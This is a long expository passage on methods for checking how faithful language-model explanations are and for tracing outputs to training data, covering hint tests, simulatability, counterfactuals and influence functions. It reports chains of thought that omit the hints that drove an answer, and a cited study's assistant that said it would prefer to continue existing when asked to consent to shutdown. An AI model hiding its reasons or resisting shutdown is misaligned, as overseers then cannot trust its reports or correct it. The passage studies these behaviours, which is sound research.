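They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose chains of thought left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied two tests to these chains. The first replaces the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changes, the model must have used the chain. Up to 60% of the chains passed, depending on the model and the hint. The second trains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), at least half of the chains suitable for this test passed. Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) did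 better on the first test and worse on the second, so a model's result depends on the test. Dhaini and colleagues also found that measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially about the same explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer for prompt $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the chain that the model writes for it. Then, averaged over questions,

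$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

The program finds the indirect effect by combining the original prompt with the chain the model wrote when the hint was present. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain, 0.40 when only the hint is added to the prompt, and 0.35 when only the chain is replaced. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. For a hint about a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, although the chains didn't mention the professor.

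So the chains did influence the answers, but this doesn't make them true accounts of why the model gave those answers. A chain that argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint also has an indirect effect, but its reader doesn't learn why the model argued for that answer. In the nurse example, the sentences about age and skills may well have contributed to the choice, but they don't show the part that gender played.

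Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models mention the hint more often if they get more attempts. With 16 chains per question, Gemma 3 had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Part of this rise is automatic, though. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 0.81. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the rise isn't just luck, but a very low chance per attempt would produce the same flat result. In any case, a user normally reads only one chain.

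Distinguishing incomplete explanations from false ones is still useful. An omission matters most when it leads the reader to expect the wrong behaviour, and one can test directly whether it does.

### Predicting the model's other answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measure simulatability, or how well an observer who has the model's explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. They chose this measure partly because hint tests work only on models that fall for hints, and they expect this to become rare as models improve. The open-weight models that Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of cases.

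In their test, a model receives a description of, say, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains the prediction. A second model, the predictor, sees this question and answer along with the description of a similar patient. It guesses what the first model will answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

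$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so they removed 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, turned into text with a template. The two records in a pair come from the real data and differ in at most two features, which avoids impossible cases such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Eighteen models answered the questions, some of the time explaining before the answer and some of the time after it. The results are averages over both orders and over five predictors.

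Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The table shows one small and one large model from each family. Its last column gives the share of cases that the researchers call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
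|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
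| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. Without explanations, all five predictors tended to expect changes that didn't happen, so some of the gain comes from correcting this bias. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. The two strongest predictors started with higher accuracy and improved by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Explanations reduced the errors of the two strongest by a little under a quarter and those of the others by about a third.

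Chance explains less than half of the remaining errors. Because models sample their answers, even a predictor that always chose a model's most likely answer would sometimes be wrong. For Qwen 3 32B, such a predictor would reach a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with explanations.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car can continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

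The figures for highly misleading explanations, about 5% to 15%, include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, so the explanations didn't necessarily cause all of the errors.

The average gain also varied widely between subjects, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all the Gemma 3 models had negative gains, including −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. For predictions of income, explanations were no more misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't. In the breast cancer data, the risk of a misleading explanation was greatest when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne, Kang and colleagues conclude that most failures in their data come from the difficulty of describing how a relevant feature affects the prediction, not from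 an attempt to hide a bias. That conclusion may not apply to questions designed to bring out social bias, such as the one about the nurses.

Explanations written for the user gave larger gains than full chains of thought from the Qwen 3 models, although the chains were 5.4 times as long on average. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts in so much text, so this result doesn't show that the chains were less truthful.

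### Whether a model has special knowledge of itself

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains no information about the model that wrote it. For example, anyone could write a sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease. To test this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They left out predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

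Self-explanations were better than explanations by other models in all five families. Their average gains ranged from 30.2% to 35.9%, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the other models' explanations. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and remained when the other model was generally stronger.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 about an employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors guessed its new answer correctly when they had its own explanation, and incorrectly when they had Claude's.

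This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider lacks, but the amount is small, since another model's explanation provided roughly 90% of the gain. A model that has written a chain of thought can also draw on it when it explains itself. This can't fully account for the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such chains and still had one, though it was the smallest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call the advantage an introspection effect, but a less demanding interpretation is possible. If a model generally gives a lot of weight to how long someone has worked at a company, this may shape both its predictions and what it writes about employees. Its explanations would then be informative even if it had no access to what happened during a particular prediction.

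### Asking a model to change its own answer

A self-written counterfactual makes a claim about the model that one can check with a single run. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in three steps. The model first labelled a text. It then received the text and its label, with an instruction to make minimal changes that would produce the opposite label. Finally, it labelled the edited text in a separate prompt. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the label changed:

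| Model | Film reviews (%) | Whether one text implies another (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3B | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0 | 93.7 |

Across both tasks, both families and three ways of wording the request, the flip rate rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size. Most of the rise came among models with up to 8 billion parameters. At the average pace, Llama's flip rate would have risen by about 37 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which is a little more than three doublings. It rose by only 2.5 points on film reviews and 22.4 on the other task. The two largest Qwen models had about the same flip rate. The rate also can't exceed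 100%, so it can't keep rising at the average pace.

A model can also achieve a high flip rate without much self-knowledge. In the researchers' example, the original review calls a film "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", and the edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any competent classifier would label the two versions differently, so a model can succeed by writing a clearly favourable review, without knowing which words determined its own label. The smallest models' very low flip rates on film reviews may likewise reflect an inability to follow the instructions rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

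Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the decisive words first and then change only those. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made the edits to film reviews smaller and brought them closer to the passages that people had marked as evidence. But the flip rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9%, which means the explanations were less often true of the model.

### The smallest change that would be enough

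Ordinary text can be edited in too many ways for anyone to check whether a given edit is the smallest that would change a model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using descriptions with only two to four features. In one task, for example, the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 from their age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 combinations. The researchers asked each model about all of them and so found exactly where its answers changed.

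They measured the distance $d$ between two descriptions by dividing the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. If $x$ is the original description, $x'$ the model's counterfactual and $x^*$ the nearest description that actually gets the other answer, then

$$\text{excess distance}=d(x,x')-d(x,x^*)$$

In the house-price task, descriptions have four features, including one to five bedrooms and one to four bathrooms. Suppose adding one bedroom is enough to change the model's answer. The distance for that edit is (1/4)/4 = 0.06. If the model instead adds two bedrooms and a bathroom, the distance is (2/4 + 1/3)/4 = 0.21, so the excess is about 0.15.

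When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always produced one that changed their own answer, but the edits were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. From that answer, the user learns only that the model predicts high prices for large houses.

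When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models made edits that were too small. For income, the average share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. On average, the models found a smallest sufficient change in 14.9% of cases, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task. More capable models were not clearly better. In practice, a clinician might ask what blood pressure would have led the model to predict a low risk, and the model would give a specific number that would usually be wrong.

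Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out two simple causes of the failed counterfactuals. The models' answers were stable enough for the question to make sense, since 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original task. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 was right every time it had to pick the nearest of four descriptions.

The models seem to fail because they don't predict their own answers. In the 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly considered what it would answer itself, and it often wrote as if some other model were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers at each step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate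 conversation.

These results fit with the high flip rates for edited reviews, because in both experiments the models succeeded when they could make large changes. They also fit with the gains in predictability, because an explanation can correctly convey that blood pressure matters, and in which direction, even when the model cannot predict the value at which its own answer would change.

### Larger models

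*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that larger models explain themselves better. The researchers tested 75 models from 13 families by changing the input slightly and comparing whether the change affected the answer with whether the explanation mentioned it. Larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on all their measures.

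Results differ in other studies. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) found a mixed trend when they compared the parts of the input that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. The last column of the table describes how the quality of explanations changed with the models' size or general ability.

| Study | Models | What counts as a good explanation | Trend |
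|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | 75 | It mentions the changes that affected the answer | Rising |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | 10 | The model's edit changes its own label | Rising, flatter among large models |
| Mayne, Kang and colleagues | 18 | It helps to predict other answers | Rising among small models only |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | several | It depends on the same parts of the input as the answer | Mixed |
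| Young | 12 | It acknowledges the hint that changed the answer | None clear |
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | 7 | It gives the smallest change that alters the answer | None clear |
| Matton and colleagues | 3 | It mentions the concepts that influenced the answer | Falling |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different ranges of model size. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain in predictability rose at every step, from 11.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% with 32 billion, but the last doubling or so added less than two points. In Gemma 3, the gain peaked at 4 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones. Among the models of known size that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested, the smallest had 27 billion parameters, which is above the range where the other studies found the steepest rise. A study that includes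 very small models will tend to find a rising trend, because these models do badly at almost everything.

The evidence that explanations become less faithful as models get larger is weak. Matton and colleagues had a language model identify the concepts in each question, such as people's wealth or what they were doing, and then remove or change them one at a time. They measured how much each change shifted the distribution of the tested model's answers and how often its explanations presented that concept as an influence. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between these two measures across concepts. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. Each test used only 30 questions, and the 90% intervals are wide. On the social bias questions, they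 run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The comparison also covers only three models from two companies, so any effect of size can't be separated from differences in training.

The reasons behind the scores are more informative than the scores themselves. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had therefore contributed to its caution, but its explanations never cited wealth. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training produced this behaviour, which was more pronounced in GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 more often gave explanations that hid a social bias.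 It therefore scored higher, although its failures were arguably more harmful.

The choice of measure accounts for other differences. Rewriting a review so that its label changes is largely a writing task, which larger models do better. Finding the exact point at which the model's own answer changes is a different ability, and nothing in ordinary training encourages it. Whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint seems to depend more on how the developers trained the model than on its size. In Young's test, size accounted for only 7% of the variation between models. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think have the same number of parameters, but QwQ acknowledged hints in 56.3% of cases and OLMo in 81.0%.

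Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training. The gain in predictability stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text, then generally rose during the later stages that turned them into assistants, although their size didn't change.

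## Tracing a prediction to the training texts

The film-review classifier that relied on "7/10" must have learned to do so from its training reviews, but word scores and self-explanations don't identify which ones. Training data attribution tries to find the training examples whose absence would have changed a given output. Attribution to the prompt is similar, but it only requires running the model again without a given sentence, whereas removing a training example means training the model again.

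### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect of a removal without retraining. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L$ is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Suppose that one example $z$ receives a little extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The minimum then moves slightly from its old position $\hat\theta$. The gradient of the total loss is zero at any minimum, so the new position satisfies, approximately,

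$$H(\theta-\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, this time with respect to the parameters. The parameters therefore shift by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test text gives the estimated change in that loss:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}})\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

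A positive value means that the model would have done worse on the test text without $z$.

The gradient for $z$ describes how the example pulls on the parameters, and the gradient for the test text describes which parameters its prediction is sensitive to. The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other examples. Removing $z$ changes the parameters little in directions that the other examples strongly constrain, but much more in directions they barely constrain. When Koh and Liang left out this term for a classifier of handwritten digits, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction, although many actually harmed it.

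The estimate can be checked on a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The loss on an example $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and the training examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets $\theta$ to their mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is −3, so the predicted shift from removing that example is −3/3 = −1. The true shift is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the predicted shift would differ from the true one by only 0.1%.

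For the digit classifier, Koh and Liang removed influential examples one at a time and retrained, and the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The method is harder to apply to large language models. With $p$ parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian $H$ takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, and for a billion parameters $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries. The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, but developers usually stop training before that, and many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse.

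### EK-FAC and the 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller tables, $A\otimes S$. $A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Since

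$$(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$$

the program only has to invert the small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means two tables of a million entries instead of one with a trillion. A further step re-estimates from data how strong the curvature is in each direction, and a small constant added to the curvature guarantees that an inverse exists.

With these changes, the result estimates how the finished model would shift towards an added example if a penalty kept its parameters and predictions close to their current values. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this modified target, not against retraining, and they expect the method to miss larger reorganisations during training.

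"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, an assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but described similar situations, including a scene with the spaceship computer Hal and a story of a man dying of thirst in a desert. Larger models showed such abstract connections more consistently, including in programming, in mathematics and across languages.

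The influence was spread over many training texts, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a handful of them. Surprisingly, a text had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. So "Paris is the capital of France" should contribute very little when a model completes "The capital of France is", because the answer comes first.

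The bishops and the spaceship hint at what caused the reply, but they don't prove it. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training texts and used only part of each layer's parameters. The reply also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the scores describe models before fine-tuning.

### Shrinking the gradients

*TRAK* (2023) reduces the cost by compressing the gradients. It multiplies each gradient $g$, a list of $p$ numbers, by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter list of $k$ numbers, $\phi=P^{\top}g$. Random projections approximately preserve how similar two gradients are. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) sets out the method, the scores of all training examples for a text $z$ are

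$$\tau(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

$\Phi$ contains the compressed gradients of the training examples. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian and has only $k\times k$ entries. $Q$ gives less weight to training examples that the model already predicts with confidence. TRAK can also average the results over several separately trained models.

Projecting to too few dimensions hides the influential examples. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ shrinks the scores of influential examples to about $k/d$ of their original size, but shrinks the bound on the scores of unrelated examples only to $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its original size. If $k/d$ is 1/10,000, the scores of influential examples become about 10,000 times smaller, while those of unrelated examples may become only 100 times smaller. However,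 in TRAK's own tests, accuracy rose with $k$ only up to a point and then fell.

Compression has made it possible to search an entire pretraining corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in the model's training data. Such methods normally need one or two extra passes over the training data. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids these by saving compressed gradients during training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, its overhead is a quarter of that of the best existing tool.

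### Checking the estimates by retraining

The usual check removes random sets of examples and retrains the model without them. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, for instance, drew 300 random sets $S_1,\dots,S_{300}$, each with 1% of the training data, and trained 300 models. For every set they compared the true change in a test loss, $\Delta(S_j)$, with the predicted change $\hat\Delta(S_j)$, which is the sum of the estimated effects of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two:

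$$\text{LDS}=\rho\bigl(\hat\Delta(S_j),\,\Delta(S_j)\bigr)$$

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the removals perfectly by their effect.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) reported in *MAGIC* that earlier methods did no better than random guessing on this test for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, while their own method scored 0.97. MAGIC works backwards through every step of the recorded training run to calculate exactly how the final loss responds to the weight of each example, rather than approximating the Hessian. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, while those methods predict an average over training runs with different random choices.

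MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for each output it explains, and each pass takes about as much compute as training the model. It also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures need adjustment to do so. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of outputs. For 500 predictions by a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, MAGIC scored 0.995 with 500 passes. Their method, SPELL, scored 0.55 with 100 passes and 0.39 with 50. SPELL did better than the alternatives with the same number of passes, but was much less accurate than MAGIC.

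High scores on random removals don't guarantee good answers to the questions people usually have. Someone who wants to know the effect of an author's work will remove a group of closely related texts, and a random 1% of the texts rarely includes much of any such group. Adding up the separate effects of texts is least reliable when they are related, because they may be redundant, like "awful" and "dreadful" in a review.

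### Gunn's deletion result

*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that the effect of removing a group of examples can be predicted without assuming that their individual effects add up. The number of training runs required doesn't depend on the number of training examples. The proof uses the stability assumption that Liaw and colleagues later borrowed for prompts, but applies it to training examples instead of prompt units. Here $f(w)$ is the model's output when training ignores each example $i$ to the degree $w_i$, and $\alpha$ again limits the size of the interactions.

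The method trains the model many times, each time with a random direction $\psi$ that assigns a complex number to every example. In these runs the example weights depend on a variable $z$, and the computer carries polynomials in $z$ through the whole of training instead of ordinary numbers. The coefficient of $z^r$ in the result, $c_{r}$, combines all the interactions among $r$ examples in that direction. To predict the output without a set $D$, one averages over the $k$ runs:

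$$f(\mathbf 1_D)\approx\sum_{r=0}^{s}\binom{n+r-1}{r}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_{i,r}\,\langle\psi_i,\mathbf 1_D\rangle^{r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the highest order included, and $\langle\psi_i,\mathbf 1_D\rangle$ is the sum of the (conjugated) random numbers of the deleted examples. Interactions involving other examples average out. Unlike MAGIC, the method lets us choose which output to explain after training.

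The number of training runs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many runs. With the constants in the proof, reaching an error of 0.1 (in units of $\alpha(4\sqrt d)$ for $d$ deleted examples) with 99% confidence requires training and storing about 80,000 models. The constants probably overestimate the number needed, but even a few hundred runs are infeasible for a large language model.

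Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a tiny model that learns to generate names, using 500 random directions. Gunn removed the 18 training names that contain an "x" and predicted the loss on "max". Including second- and third-order interactions gave better predictions than adding up separate effects. The terms of the expansion also shrank quickly, as stability requires. Nobody yet knows whether this holds for large models, since Gunn did not examine how stability changes with the size of the model or its training data.

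### Whether the top-ranked texts contain the evidence

Most users care less about a correlation over random removals than about whether the top-ranked texts are the right ones. Early results for language models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian, training that hadn't converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that parameters can change without changing behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity filtering and facts, found that no method was best at every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough.

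In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that TRAK and EK-FAC were less accurate when many documents taught the same fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right ones were among its top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's figure to almost zero.

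The usual loss, $-\log p$, turned out to be part of the problem. Its gradient for a token is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr)$$

When a model has learned a fact well, it may give the decisive token a probability of 0.99. The factor $1-p$ then cuts that token's contribution to a hundredth, and less relevant words in the document outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. With these changes, a simple comparison of gradients found 100% of the correct documents in one of their settings, up from 1%.

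They then tested the change on another set of facts by removing the top-ranked texts and retraining. Removing the texts that a better method ranks highest should lower accuracy more. At the largest number of removals, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new loss, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is stronger evidence than the invented facts alone, because it shows that removing the texts affected the retrained models' accuracy.

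In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish in advance which training sentences taught a model a grammatical construction. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with and without all the sentences containing that construction. If only the full model preferred "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore", it must have learned this from the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential were among those removed. The best results ranged from 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", to 86% for phrases like "there are few cars". K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and comparing gradients without any Hessian was the worst.

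Many of the other sentences were related to the construction. "The boy hurt his knee" can plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", so counting it as an error may be too strict. BM25, a standard search formula that compares only words, was perfect at finding sentences with reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one part. Retraining without the sentences that linked the two parts, and without many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy on these facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could evidently get many answers right from other texts, or from a general tendency to favour certain answers, so there may be no short list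 of responsible sentences to find.

### Finding the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a much simpler approach. It searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that match part of a model's output word for word, and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. The search relies on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. Like influence functions, OLMoTrace needs access to the training data, which many developers keep closed.

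A match is easy to verify, but it only shows where the words occur. The model might have written the same words without that document, especially if the phrase is common. A long, unusual passage found in a single document is much better evidence of copying, though still indirect. Matching also misses texts that influenced a reply without sharing its wording, such as the spaceship scene that influenced the reply about being shut down.

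Small changes to a text can keep OLMoTrace from matching it to its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each changed name interrupted the match, and OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

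Searching the training data and estimating influence can complement each other. Gunn gives the example of an artist who suspects that a model's output derives from their work. A search would find the artist's works, and a deletion method would then estimate how likely the model would have been to produce the same output if it had not been trained on them.

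## From single predictions to statements about a domain

Word scores, self-explanations and searches of the training data all start from one output. People often have more general questions, such as whether a film-review classifier ignores stop words, which are common words like "the" and "for" that carry little meaning. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show how easily a single explanation can suggest an answer. When their classifier, a version of RoBERTa, labelled a sentence positive, SHAP gave "memorable" the highest score in it, 0.48, and "for" only −0.02. From this one sentence, a reader might conclude that strongly positive words get high scores and that the classifier ignores stop words.

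People measure a classifier's accuracy by counting correct labels over a whole test set, because one correct label could be luck. A claim about what a classifier relies on needs similar counts of how many words the claim applies to and for how many of them it is true.

### Adding up scores word by word

The simplest approach is to explain every text in a collection and combine the results for each word. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that both totals and averages can go wrong. Suppose that a method marks the decisive words in each negative review. Let $A^+$ be the number of times it marks a given word, and $A^-$ the number of times the word occurs unmarked. Two existing formulas are

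$$G_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{A^+},\qquad G_{\text{average}}=\frac{A^+}{A^++A^-}$$

The total favours frequent words, which collect many marks by accident. The average favours rare words, since a word that occurs once and gets a mark has a perfect score. Mor and colleagues instead assume that only a share $\alpha$ of the marks are right, and that the wrong ones fall on words in the same proportions as in unmarked text. The corrected score is then

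$$q=\frac1\alpha\cdot\frac{A^+}{\sum A^+}-\Bigl(\frac1\alpha-1\Bigr)\frac{A^-}{\sum A^-}$$

where the sums run over all words. For example, if the reviews contain 100,000 words, of which the method marks 2,000, and $\alpha$ is 0.5:

| Word | Occurrences | Marked | Total | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 10,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| "dreadful" | 100 | 90 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
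| an actor's name | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Only the corrected score puts "dreadful" first.

Combined scores can reveal patterns that nobody would think to look for. For example, "Christmas" was one of the words that most strongly pushed a BERT classifier towards labelling Amazon reviews of toys and games as spam. The main drawback is computing time. Explaining 10,000 documents took Mor and colleagues almost two days with the released software and more than an hour after they improved the code. Further shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster with little loss of quality.

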